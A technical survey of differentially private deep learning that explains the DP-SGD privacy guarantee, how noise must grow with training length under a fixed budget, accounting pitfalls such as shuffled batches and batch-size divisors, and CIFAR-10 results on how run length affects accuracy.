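# Open problems in differentially private deep learning: how long training can run, and whether complex datasets can be learned

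## What private training changes, and the two questions it leaves open

Differentially private deep learning trains neural networks in a way that limits how much the finished network can reveal about any single training example. It combines stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual algorithm for training neural networks, with differential privacy, a mathematical standard that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about databases. The main drawback is that privately trained networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, sometimes so much less that they are useless.

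Private training is needed because ordinary training can memorize individual records. It repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve predictions on the training examples, without distinguishing general patterns from the details of one record, and a large network has room for both. Attackers can exploit this. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites attacks that extracted training text from a large language model and others that reconstructed training images from a classifier. Another attack, membership inference, aims only to establish whether a given record was in the training set, but that is harmful enough if the set consists of patients with one disease. According to *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022), both kinds of attack search for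 data points that make the observed model more likely. Differential privacy caps how much more likely any one data point can make it.

### The guarantee

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra example. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained networks,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

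and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Whatever network comes out, it would have come out nearly as readily without the example in question, and e^ε measures the "nearly". The values of ε and δ that a whole training run may not exceed are its privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the network cannot depend on the data at all. The guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and any amount of side knowledge, and no later processing of the network can weaken it.

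The small δ is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. The usual advice is to keep it well below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, because the definition permits an algorithm that exposes each record outright with probability δ, and therefore δN records on average (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023, *How to DP-fy ML*). The method that this literature mostly uses does not fail in that way. Its guarantee loosens gradually, so for any smaller δ some larger ε still holds. That may be why image experiments tolerate a δ close to 1/N, such as the customary 10⁻⁵ for a dataset of 50,000 images, which makes δN equal to 0.5.

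An old survey technique illustrates ε near 1. To ask people an embarrassing yes-or-no question, the surveyor has each respondent flip a coin in private. On heads the respondent answers truthfully, and on tails a second flip decides the answer. The true answer comes out 75% of the time, three times as often as the false one, so e^ε = 3 and ε = log 3, about 1.1. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, notes that this much privacy was enough to win respondents' trust decades before anyone defined ε.

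For a trained network, differential privacy limits how sure an attacker can become that a particular record was in the training set. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that when δ = 0, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) sure. That is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, which on its face is little useful protection. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, the privacy researcher who writes as Ted notes that at ε = 7, an attacker with a 10% suspicion could become more than 99% certain.

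These figures assume the worst algorithm with a given ε, and private training of neural networks does considerably better. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) computed the full trade-off between false alarms and correct detections for one real training run at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who wrongly accuses 10% of non-members can catch at most 61% of members. Someone who knew only the pair (8, 10⁻⁵) would have to allow for 99.95%. In their conversion tables, the figure for ε = 1 is roughly 15%, against 10% for blind guessing. So ε = 1 gives a membership attacker very little advantage over guessing, while ε = 8 still limits the attacker, but only loosely.

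Specialists disagree about which values of ε are acceptable. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications. Above 10, they want other evidence, such as simulated attacks, before anyone releases a model. Most results on images and text fall between 1 and 10, largely because complex networks begin to work in that range.

### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary SGD, each step draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the error on them, the direction in weight space in which the error rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the private version its standard form for neural networks, now known as DP-SGD. One step goes as follows.

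1. Sample. Each of the N training examples enters the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The expected number in the batch is the batch size B = qN; the actual number varies from step to step.
2. Clip. The algorithm computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch. Any gradient longer than the clipping bound C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
3. Sum the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one example can now shift this sum by at most C.
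4. Add noise. Every coordinate of the sum receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update. The algorithm divides the noisy sum by B, multiplies it by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights.

In one line, with w for the weights and ξ for a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·ξ ]

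Without clipping, a single example's gradient could be arbitrarily long, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Because the noise is scaled in proportion to C, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on C. A privacy accountant, the calculation that gives the total (ε, δ), uses only σ, q and the number of steps T. C does affect accuracy, since a small C distorts the gradients and a large C adds more noise. After the division by B, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σC/B, so for a given C, the noise-to-batch ratio σ/B determines how noisy each step is.

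An epoch is the number of steps needed to process as many examples as the dataset contains, so a run of T steps lasts E = TB/N epochs. With B = 600 and N = 60,000, an epoch takes 100 steps, and 10,000 steps make 100 epochs. Whether private training is "long" depends on whether one counts steps or epochs. A run by De and colleagues, which Gomez and colleagues later analysed, took only 2,000 steps, but each batch held about 16,400 of the 50,000 images, so it lasted about 655 epochs.

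### Why ordinary training habits mislead

An extra epoch of ordinary training takes only computer time, so practitioners commonly keep going until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. In DP-SGD, every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Taking more steps under the same ε and δ requires raising σ or shrinking the batch, which makes every step noisier, including the early ones, so the length of the run becomes a decision to make beforehand. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, since choosing them midway can invalidate the accounting.

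Private training also mostly removes the usual reason for stopping early, which is that ordinary networks eventually overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new data. Abadi and colleagues found only a small gap between training and test accuracy under DP-SGD. De and colleagues found that gains in training accuracy usually carried over to test accuracy, and that it usually helped to remove the regularisation that practitioners add against overfitting. If accuracy falls when private training runs longer, the added noise is therefore a likelier cause than overfitting.

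Small batches take little compute and work well in ordinary training, but they do worse in private training because the noise in the gradient sum is the same size whether the batch holds 60 examples or 6,000. Large networks appear to be at an even greater disadvantage. Noise goes into every coordinate, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. With σ = 4 and a million weights, the noise vector has length about 4,000C, while 600 clipped gradients can add up to at most 600C. Kurakin and colleagues concluded from their early experiments that smaller networks tend to do better at strict privacy budgets. De and colleagues disagree, and report that standard large architectures work well with proper tuning. Comparing these lengths doesn't settle the question, because random noise partly cancels over many steps while a consistent signal adds up.

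Some standard components must be removed for a different reason. Batch normalisation layers rescale each example's internal values using averages over the batch, so one image can alter the gradients of all the others. Clipping each gradient separately then no longer bounds one image's influence. Kurakin and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its averages within a single example.

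DP-SGD is also slower than ordinary training because it needs the length of each example's gradient, whereas ordinary software computes one gradient for the whole batch. Kurakin and colleagues found that a private epoch on CIFAR-10 with one widely used library took about ten times as long as an ordinary one with the same library. With their own faster code, an epoch of a mid-sized network on ImageNet took 555 seconds on eight processors, compared with 276 without privacy. Slower epochs allow fewer experiments, and experimenting on private data also weakens the privacy guarantee.

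### The datasets, and what "complex" means

Most of the evidence comes from a few public image collections that stand in for sensitive data.

| Dataset | Contents | Training images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 60,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format, other images | 50,000 | 100 |
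| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | about 1.28 million | 1,000 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays from about 65,000 patients | about 224,000 | 14 findings, several possible at once |
| EyePACS | photographs of the retina, in the public competition set | about 35,000 | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease |

A dataset is complex here if it has many classes, many of its examples are rare, and a network has to learn the features that tell the classes apart. Size is a separate property that helps private training. For a fixed batch size, a larger N means a smaller q, so each step uses less of the privacy budget. ImageNet is both far larger and far more complex than CIFAR-10, which has made it hard to predict how well private training would work on it.

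Rarity matters because clipping lets one example move the weights by at most ηC/B in a step, and noise is added on top, so the network learns mainly patterns that many examples share. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of each class and CIFAR-100 only 500. The medical datasets are small, and their classes are uneven. The most severe grade makes up about 2% of the EyePACS training images, some 700 photographs, and it is the most important grade for a screening programme to catch. Text from the web has no classes in this sense, but many of the names and facts in it occur only a handful of times.

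Medical data also complicate the guarantee, because the definition above protects one example and CheXpert has more than three X-rays per patient on average. Ponomareva and colleagues set out the standard result that a guarantee of ε for one image weakens to 3ε for a patient with three images, while δ grows much faster. A network with ε = 8 per image would give such a patient only ε = 24.

The first experiments already showed that features are difficult to learn privately. For MNIST, Abadi and colleagues used a private version of principal component analysis to compress each image from 784 numbers to 60, and then trained a network with a single hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, they took the visual features from the lower layers of a network trained without privacy on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public data, and trained only the upper layers with DP-SGD.

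### How the two questions arose

Noisy gradient descent predates its use in deep learning. Ponomareva and colleagues trace it to Song and colleagues, who applied it to linear classifiers in 2013, and to Bassily and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that randomly sampling batches reduces the privacy loss of each step. The prospects for neural networks looked poor. Abadi and colleagues estimated that an earlier system for training a network jointly among several parties had a total privacy loss on MNIST of several thousand per participant. A much tighter privacy accountant let them bring the figure down to single digits, with ε of 0.5, 2 and 8 on MNIST and 2, 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

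Both open questions appear in that paper. Abadi and colleagues observed that a higher noise level allows more epochs within the same privacy budget, and that the choice of noise level strongly affects accuracy. They found that private training lowered accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and about 7 on CIFAR-10, even with the borrowed features. They left closing that gap to others and expected larger datasets to help.

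For several years few researchers tested that expectation on large datasets. Kurakin and colleagues noted in early 2022 that most papers still evaluated their methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or the small tables of the UCI repository. They tried ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes, at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Simply replacing SGD with DP-SGD gave close to zero accuracy at any reasonable ε. They also asked whether, with ε fixed, it is better to train longer with more noise or for fewer epochs with less noise.

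The first question is how long training can run. The best number of epochs depends on the batch size, learning rate and clipping bound, so a full answer has to account for all three. The second question is whether a network can learn a complex dataset well under a budget strict enough to give meaningful privacy, and how much any success depends on features learned from public data. The questions are connected because learning features from scratch takes many steps, and a privacy budget limits the number of steps.

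## How the privacy budget limits the number of epochs

A training run can take any number of steps T and stay within a given ε and δ if the noise multiplier σ is large enough. The privacy budget therefore sets no maximum number of epochs, but it determines how much noise each step needs. For most runs, a short formula comes close to the σ that a privacy accountant would calculate.

### Adding up the privacy loss

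An attacker who sees the result of one step of DP-SGD can gather evidence about whether a particular record took part by comparing how probable that result was with and without the record. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is the step's privacy loss. Ratios from successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and the attacker's evidence from the whole run is the sum of the losses. This accumulation of privacy loss is called composition.

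The simplest way to account for privacy loss is to add up the worst case for every step. If each of 10,000 steps satisfied ε = 0.01, the total would be ε = 100, which gives no meaningful protection. But the loss would reach that total only if every step leaked as much as possible in the same direction, and the noise makes this extremely unlikely. As *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains, the privacy loss of a step with a small ε lies between −ε and ε, with a mean of at most ε²/2 and a variance of at most ε². The sum over the 10,000 steps therefore has a mean of at most 0.5 and a standard deviation of at most 1. If we allow a probability of δ = 10⁻⁵ that the loss exceeds the bound, the run satisfies ε ≈ 5.3. The mean grows in proportion to the number of steps T, and the standard deviation grows like √T. Because the mean is small over the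 useful range, ε grows roughly like √T there.

Accountants differ in how they track the distribution of this sum. One family, descended from the accountant of Abadi and colleagues, uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits the average of powers of the probability ratio. These averages are easy to add up, but converting them to ε and δ makes the guarantee slightly looser than necessary. "Lossless" accountants avoid this by tracking the entire distribution numerically, so most researchers have assumed they give tighter bounds. In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) found an exception. When every batch has the same fixed size and the guarantee covers replacing one record with another, a Rényi accountant can assume a less pessimistic worst case, which gives a smaller ε in some settings but not in others.

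Random sampling reduces the privacy loss far more than any refinement of this kind. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a person whose record is not in the batch has perfect privacy for that step, and the attacker doesn't know which batches the record was in. The size of the reduction can be shown with the paper's measure of privacy for a whole run, a single number μ. A run has level μ if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. Many small privacy losses add up to a nearly normal total, by a central limit theorem that goes back to *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), so a long run of DP-SGD has such a μ to a good approximation.

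Suppose training runs for T = 2,500 steps with σ = 3.0 on N = 45,000 examples, and δ = 10⁻⁵. If every example took part in every step, μ would be √T/σ, or 16.7, and ε would be over 200. With batches of 4,096 in a fixed order that the attacker knows, each example takes part once per epoch. The run lasts about 228 epochs, so μ is √228/3, or 5.0, and ε is about 33. If each example instead enters each batch at random with probability q = 4,096/45,000 ≈ 0.091, μ falls to 1.56 and ε to about 7.4.

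### From a target ε to a noise level

The figure for random sampling comes from the formula of Bu and colleagues:

μ ≈ q · √( T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) )

In units of the clipping bound C, the record shifts the noisy sum by 1 in the worst case, and the noise has standard deviation σ. We define r as the probability of the observed sum with this shift, divided by its probability without it. When the record is absent, r has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Since the record enters the batch only with probability q, the attacker's ratio is 1 + q(r − 1), whose variance is q² times that of r. Over T steps the variances add up to Tq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), and μ is the square root of that total.

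A second formula turns μ into ε and δ, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution:

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 1.56 gives ε ≈ 7.4, and ε = 8 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.67. At μ = 1.56, a membership attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate can detect at most 61% of members, the same limit as in the real run that Gomez and colleagues analysed. For very small δ, *Counting on Dummies* (2026) gives the simpler expression ε ≈ μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ)). It overestimates ε here, at 8.7, but shows that ε rises in proportion to μ when μ is small and that the squared term dominates when μ is large. Training four times as long with σ still at 3.0 would double μ to 3.12 and raise ε from 7.4 to about 17.5.

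According to *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021), the formula for μ gives an estimate, not a strict upper bound, and is likely to be inaccurate for small numbers of steps. Bu and colleagues, who had runs of tens of thousands of steps in mind, found it very accurate in their experiments. The formula is useful for seeing how the settings trade off, but for a published guarantee, practitioners use a numerical accountant. They fix N, B, T, δ and the target ε, guess a σ, compute the resulting ε, and adjust σ until the two values of ε match. This search always succeeds because more noise always gives a smaller ε.

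With μ held at 1.56, the formula gives the following noise levels for N = 45,000 and B = 4,096.

| Steps T | Epochs | σ needed | Noise-to-batch ratio σ/B | σ/√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 57 | 1.6 | 0.0004 | 0.064 |
| 2,500 | 228 | 3.0 | 0.0007 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 910 | 5.9 | 0.0014 | 0.059 |

The run in the third row is four times as long as the one in the second, and σ is almost exactly twice as large, which matches the √T law. When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is nearly 1/σ², so the formula reduces to σ ≈ q√T/μ, or σ ≈ √(qE)/μ in terms of epochs E.

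The last column shows the noise that would remain after averaging the gradients of the entire run. It falls slightly as the run gets longer, towards a floor of q/μ = 0.058. The longest run has about 9% less of this noise than the shortest, so by this measure extra epochs would never hurt under a fixed budget. But the measure ignores how the weights change during training. Each gradient depends on where the previous noisy steps have taken the network, and a step in the 10,000-step run is 3.6 times as noisy as one in the 625-step run. If long private runs lose accuracy, this must be the reason, and only experiments can find the best length.

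When σ is small, reducing it further sharply cuts the number of steps the privacy budget allows. Under the √T law, halving σ should cut the number of steps to a quarter. With the same N, B and μ, however, σ = 2 allows about 1,030 steps (94 epochs), while σ = 1 allows about 170 (16 epochs), which is a sixth. Halving again to σ = 0.5 leaves five or six steps, about half an epoch. The approximation is unreliable for so few steps, but the steep drop has a real cause. With little noise, a batch that contains the record will sometimes produce a sum that would be almost impossible without it, and one such step reveals that the record was in the training data. The exponential in the formula reflects these rare steps. At σ = 0.5, each step uses 31 times as much of μ² as at σ = 1. So even a short run can't use nearly noiseless steps, and once σ is below about 1, training for many more epochs requires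 only a little more noise.

### Whether later epochs really cost that much

The analysis so far assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, but most organisations publish only the final model. If noise added in later steps obscures what earlier steps revealed about the training data, the standard calculation overestimates the privacy loss of long runs, and the actual loss from an extra epoch might even fall to zero.

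For one class of problems it does. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied convex losses, whose surface is a single bowl with no separate valleys. They also required the loss to be smooth, and the algorithm to push the weights back into a bounded region of diameter D whenever they left it. Under these conditions the privacy loss of the last model grows in proportion to

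min{ T, Dn/(Lη) }

where n is the size of the dataset, η the learning rate and L the greatest length of a single example's gradient. After about Dn/(Lη) steps it stops growing. Up to a constant factor, no better bound is possible.

The proof compares two runs on datasets that differ in one record. Their weights can never be further apart than D, the diameter of the region that contains them, so the proof can ignore everything before the last Dn/(Lη) steps and assume that the runs were D apart at that point. After that, a step on the same smooth convex loss never moves two sets of weights further apart, and the noise keeps hiding the distance that remains. The threshold is Dn/(Lη) steps because the differing record moves the runs apart by ηL/n per step on average, and would need that many steps to move them apart by D.

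This threshold is high in practice. Dn/(Lη) equals n times the number of full-length steps needed to cross the region, and learning requires a region at least one step wide, so the plateau begins after at least about n steps. That is 45,000 steps in the worked example, or about 4,100 epochs, compared with 910 in the longest run in the table. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount, the threshold is much lower and grows only with the logarithm of n. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) also proved a bound that levels off for these losses. A linear classifier on top of fixed, publicly learned features can have a strongly convex loss, given a suitable penalty on large weights, but a deep network trained from scratch can't.

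Neural network losses are non-convex, so two nearly identical sets of weights can move apart during training, and later steps can enlarge the effect of a record. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss that stores the attacker's evidence in the network's weight. At each step, the gradient extracts the evidence so far from the weight's higher digits, adds the evidence from the latest step, and writes the new total back into those digits. The last model then reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. Over 10,000 training runs, half with the record and half without, the measured leakage matched the standard ε at every level tested, from 1 to 10. A theorem that covers all losses therefore cannot reduce the privacy budget counted for later epochs.

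That loss is very unusual, and Annamalai left open whether ordinary ones behave the same way. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, came closer to real training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and inserted an artificial gradient of the maximum permitted length, always along the same weight. They tested for it by measuring only how far that weight had moved by the end of training. When they inserted the gradient at all 250 steps, the measured leakage matched the bound from standard accounting, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy. When they inserted it only at every fifth or every twenty-fifth step of a longer run, the measured leakage fell below the bound, and the gap grew as the insertions became rarer.

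This shortfall might mean the attack was too weak, so Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss surface. They inserted the gradient only once, at the start, and tracked the leakage over 25 steps. The attack again reached the bound when batches were large relative to the noise, but not when they were small. This suggests that small batches do leak less than the bound allows, although the leakage settled at a positive level instead of fading to zero the way it can in the convex case. The batches in this test held between 1 and 16 examples. A run with 4,096 examples per batch and σ = 3 is well within the range where the worst-case leakage reaches the bound.

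Some later work proves that the privacy loss levels off even without convexity. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes only a smooth loss and a bounded region for the weights. The number of steps drops out of its bound, and the main term grows with (D/η)² divided by the variance of the noise in the averaged gradient. That term is small only if the region is about as narrow as the noise that one step adds to one weight. In the worked example, such a region would be less than a thousandth as wide as the longest step that clipping allows. The theorem is correct, but a network confined to so small a region could hardly learn. For deep networks, a proven guarantee therefore still has to count the full privacy loss of every epoch, although the audits make it likely that typical records lose less privacy than the proof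 allows for.

### The claim that σ need not depend on T

*Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) appears to contradict the √T law. Its main result is that σ = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε) suffices for any number of rounds T, where a round is what we call a step here. If that were true for any number of epochs, private training could run indefinitely without extra noise.

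The conditions on the theorem rule this out. The result is meant for small ε, typically below 0.5, and it holds the total number of gradient computations K fixed while T varies. For batches of constant size it also requires, roughly,

T ≥ (2/ε) · (K/N)²

At a fixed batch size, the condition sets a maximum on T, although it looks like a minimum. The number of epochs, K/N, equals qT, and substituting this into the condition gives T ≤ ε/(2q²). With q = 0.091 and ε = 8, the limit is about 480 steps, or 44 epochs, and all three runs in the table exceed it. The formula gives σ ≈ 2.2 at ε = 8, but a run of 10,000 steps with that much noise would have an ε of about 27.

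The theorem allows the same number of epochs to be split into more and smaller batches without raising σ, but σ/B rises as the batches shrink, and so does the noise in each averaged gradient. In the paper's experiments on a small dataset for detecting phishing websites, at ε ≈ 0.05, single-example batches allowed the most rounds but gave poor accuracy, while batches of 26 did much better. The constant σ is also larger than necessary for short runs. For the 480-step run at ε = 8, the approximate formula gives a σ of only about 1.4.

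### When the code and the accounting disagree

The opposite mistake is to underestimate the privacy loss. The large reduction in privacy loss from random sampling depends on Poisson sampling, which decides independently for each example and each batch whether to include the example. Most deep learning software instead shuffles the dataset, splits it into batches and works through them in order. This is faster and keeps all batches the same size, which specialised processors need. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of shuffling the data but reporting the ε calculated for Poisson sampling, and shows that the true guarantee can be much weaker.

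A shuffled run uses each record exactly once per epoch. Under Poisson sampling, a record has about a 37% chance of missing an epoch's worth of batches, and this uncertainty helps to hide it. The worst case for shuffling also depends on the batches being equal in size. Suppose one record has gradient +1 and all the others have −1. The sum of the batch that contains it is then 2 higher than the sums of the other batches. If the record is blanked out, it contributes 0 instead of −1, so the sum is still 1 higher. The attacker therefore knows that one batch will stand out in each epoch and only has to judge whether its sum is higher by 1 or by 2.

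The first analysis covered a single epoch. A follow-up, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), extended it to several epochs and tested the effect on click prediction with about 46 million online advertising records. At ε = 5, shuffling needed significantly more noise than Poisson sampling, even though the comparison used a lower bound on shuffling's privacy leakage, which favors shuffling. At equal noise the two methods predicted about equally well, so shuffled training loses some accuracy when its privacy is accounted for correctly. When ε is very large, Poisson sampling needs more noise than shuffling.

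When that paper appeared, nobody had a tight upper bound on the leakage of shuffled training, and the known bounds were often no better than the bound for a fixed order. For the example run of 2,500 steps, the fixed-order bound is ε ≈ 33. A shuffled run reported as ε = 7.4 therefore has a proven guarantee of only 33, though its true ε is somewhere below that. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes this mislabelling as common among state-of-the-art systems, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still prefer shuffling for efficiency. Some published comparisons of long and short runs may therefore use values of ε that are too low.

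This can be fixed with little extra computation. Chua, Kumar and colleagues used parallel processing to draw true Poisson batches, padded small ones with zero-weight dummy examples, and dropped the surplus from the rare batches that exceeded a preset maximum. This truncation adds a tiny amount to δ. True Poisson sampling doesn't remove the underlying limits on private training, though. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives worst-case limits for shuffling that also apply to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

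Published values of ε also depend on which pairs of datasets the guarantee compares. Under the definition used so far, one dataset has one more record than the other, which shifts the gradient sum by at most C. If the definition lets one record replace another, as in Bok's analysis, the shift can reach 2C. The same σ then gives roughly twice the μ under standard accounting, so two papers can report different values of ε for identical training.

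Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. The usual proof covers the noisy gradient sum, but real code then divides that sum by a batch size. If the batch size depends on the private data, the division leaks information. They audited four published methods on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, and in each case measured more leakage in a single step than the usual proof permits. The leakage grew with the number of weights.

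How much this undermines the accounting depends on where the divisor comes from. If the software computes it as q times the exact number of private records, removing one record from 45,000 changes the size of the noise by one part in 45,000. An attacker who sees a million noisy weights can estimate the size of the noise to about one part in 1,400, which is too coarse to detect that change in a single step. Over 2,500 steps, the precision improves to one part in about 71,000, and the attacker can detect the missing record at 1.6 standard deviations. In the worst case, that leak is as large as the whole budget of μ = 1.56. Dividing by the actual number of examples in each batch is worse, because one record changes that number by a far larger fraction.

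The leak disappears if the divisor is a constant chosen beforehand, the same whether or not the record is present, because the average then contains the same information as the noisy sum. Chua, Kumar and colleagues specify dividing by the target batch size for this kind of reason, and Annamalai notes that the guarantee holds as long as both datasets use the same value. The correction by Wang and colleagues therefore doesn't change the √T law or the table above, but it does affect software. They found that successive versions of Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training, divided by the actual batch size, then the expected batch size, and in the 1.5 releases the expected size rounded down. Anyone relying on such a library has to treat the dataset's size as public or fix the divisor by hand.

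### Noise that cancels across steps

The √T law assumes that each step draws independent noise. Matrix factorisation methods instead correlate the noise across steps, so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise in the running total that determines the weights.

In a simple scheme, each step t adds z(t) − 0.9·z(t−1) to the gradient sum, where z(t) is fresh noise. Each draw of noise is added in full at one step and 90% of it is subtracted at the next, so only a tenth remains in the running total. But an attacker who sees every step can undo the subtraction. A record that entered at one step then reappears in the following steps, scaled by 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and σ must rise to hide these repeated contributions.

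The worked example has 2,500 steps and μ = 1.56. With batches in a fixed order, independent noise needs σ ≈ 9.7, and the noise in the running total reaches about 480C. Correlated noise needs σ ≈ 31, but the noise in the total reaches only about 157C. With Poisson sampling and independent noise, it reaches 150C with σ = 3.0. Correlated noise and Poisson sampling reduce the total noise by about the same amount here, but correlated noise doesn't need random batches. Combining them takes a separate analysis, because the calculation for random sampling assumes that the noise is independent across steps.

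With correlated noise, an extra epoch adds much less to the accumulated noise, but each step is much noisier, about 14 times as noisy in this example as under Poisson sampling. Later steps fully cancel this noise only if the gradients hardly change in the meantime. Because gradients do change on a curved loss surface, *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) takes curvature into account when choosing the correlations. For non-convex losses, it proves a two-term upper bound on the average squared gradient length, a measure of how far training is from settling. The first term is proportional to 1/(ηT), so it shrinks as the run gets longer. The second is proportional to ησ² and depends on how the noise is correlated. It doesn't shrink with T unless the learning rate η does.

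## How accuracy changes as private training gets longer

Whether a longer run with noisier steps improves accuracy depends on how fast noise builds up in the weights and how much the network still has to learn. A short calculation comparing the two gives an answer that depends on the learning rate.

### A model of noise and progress

In every step, the noise shifts each weight by a random amount with standard deviation ησC/B. The shifts are independent, so they add up like a random walk, and after T steps their total has standard deviation ησC√T/B. Substituting the √T law, σ ≈ q√T/μ, with q = B/N, gives

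accumulated noise per weight ≈ ηCT/(μN)

At a fixed learning rate, the accumulated noise grows in proportion to T and does not depend on the batch size. One factor of √T comes from the random walk and the other from the larger σ.

The clipped gradients also move the weights, by at most ηC per step. If every clipped gradient had length C and pointed in the same direction, the gradients would move the weights a total distance of ηCT, which grows at the same rate as the noise. For a network with 2.7 million weights trained on 45,000 images at ε = 8, the accumulated noise vector would be about 2% as long as that distance, whatever the length of the run.

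An example's gradient shrinks once the network classifies it confidently, and the gradients of the harder examples point in different directions and partly cancel. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao et al., 2025) confirmed that gradients shrink towards the end of private fine-tuning. Progress levels off while the noise keeps growing with T, so accuracy should rise to a peak and then fall.

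This changes if the learning rate falls as the run gets longer. If a run four times as long uses a quarter of the learning rate, the product ηT stays the same. The accumulated noise is then also the same, and the network moves about the same total distance in smaller steps. The model then predicts a plateau instead of a peak, so extra epochs use more computer time without lowering accuracy.

In a valley of the loss surface, the gradient pulls displaced weights back, so the noise from early steps partly fades. *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization* (Panda, Tang et al., 2024) proves a bound on the distance between a noisy run and the same run without noise. In its setting, each step shrinks the existing distance by a constant factor and then adds fresh noise, so for a given σ the distance eventually stops growing. Under a fixed privacy budget, σ still rises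 with T, so at a fixed learning rate a longer run ends up further away, but the distance grows like √T instead of T. Setting η proportional to 1/T also removes this growth.

Panda and colleagues concluded that it is enough to tune the single number r = ηT. Their theorem supports this only loosely, because it requires a strongly convex loss and because they derive r from it by treating the shrinking factor as a constant, although that factor depends on η.

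The plateau ends when runs are too short. A very short run needs a large learning rate to move the weights as far, and steps that are too large overshoot the low-loss region. Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned a small pre-trained image model on CIFAR-100, fixing the number of epochs E and varying the batch size, so larger batches meant fewer steps. At strict privacy budgets, σ√T stayed nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes, as the approximation σ√T ≈ qT/μ = E/μ predicts. Accuracy still fell when the run had fewer than about 20 steps, regardless of the number of epochs. This threshold differed between datasets.

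They also proved a bound that guarantees a single step will reduce a smooth loss on average only while the squared length of the true gradient exceeds the mean squared error of the private gradient. A longer planned run has a larger σ and therefore a larger error, so its steps lose this guarantee earlier in training. The bound is pessimistic about long runs with small learning rates because it treats random noise as a systematic error that never averages out.

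### The peak on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues tested how run length affects accuracy on a small dataset. They trained WRN-16-4, a 16-layer Wide ResNet image classifier with about 2.7 million weights, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with a privacy budget of ε = 8. They used batches of 4,096 images, without random crops or flips. For each run length, they calculated the noise level σ that the budget required and retuned the learning rate.

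Accuracy on 5,000 held-out images was highest at a noise level of σ ≈ 3.0, which allows about 2,500 steps, or 228 epochs. Shorter runs with less noise and longer runs with more noise were both less accurate. Accuracy on the training images peaked at the same noise level, which rules out overfitting as the cause of the decline in longer runs. The 40-layer WRN-40-4 showed the same pattern with batches of 16,384.

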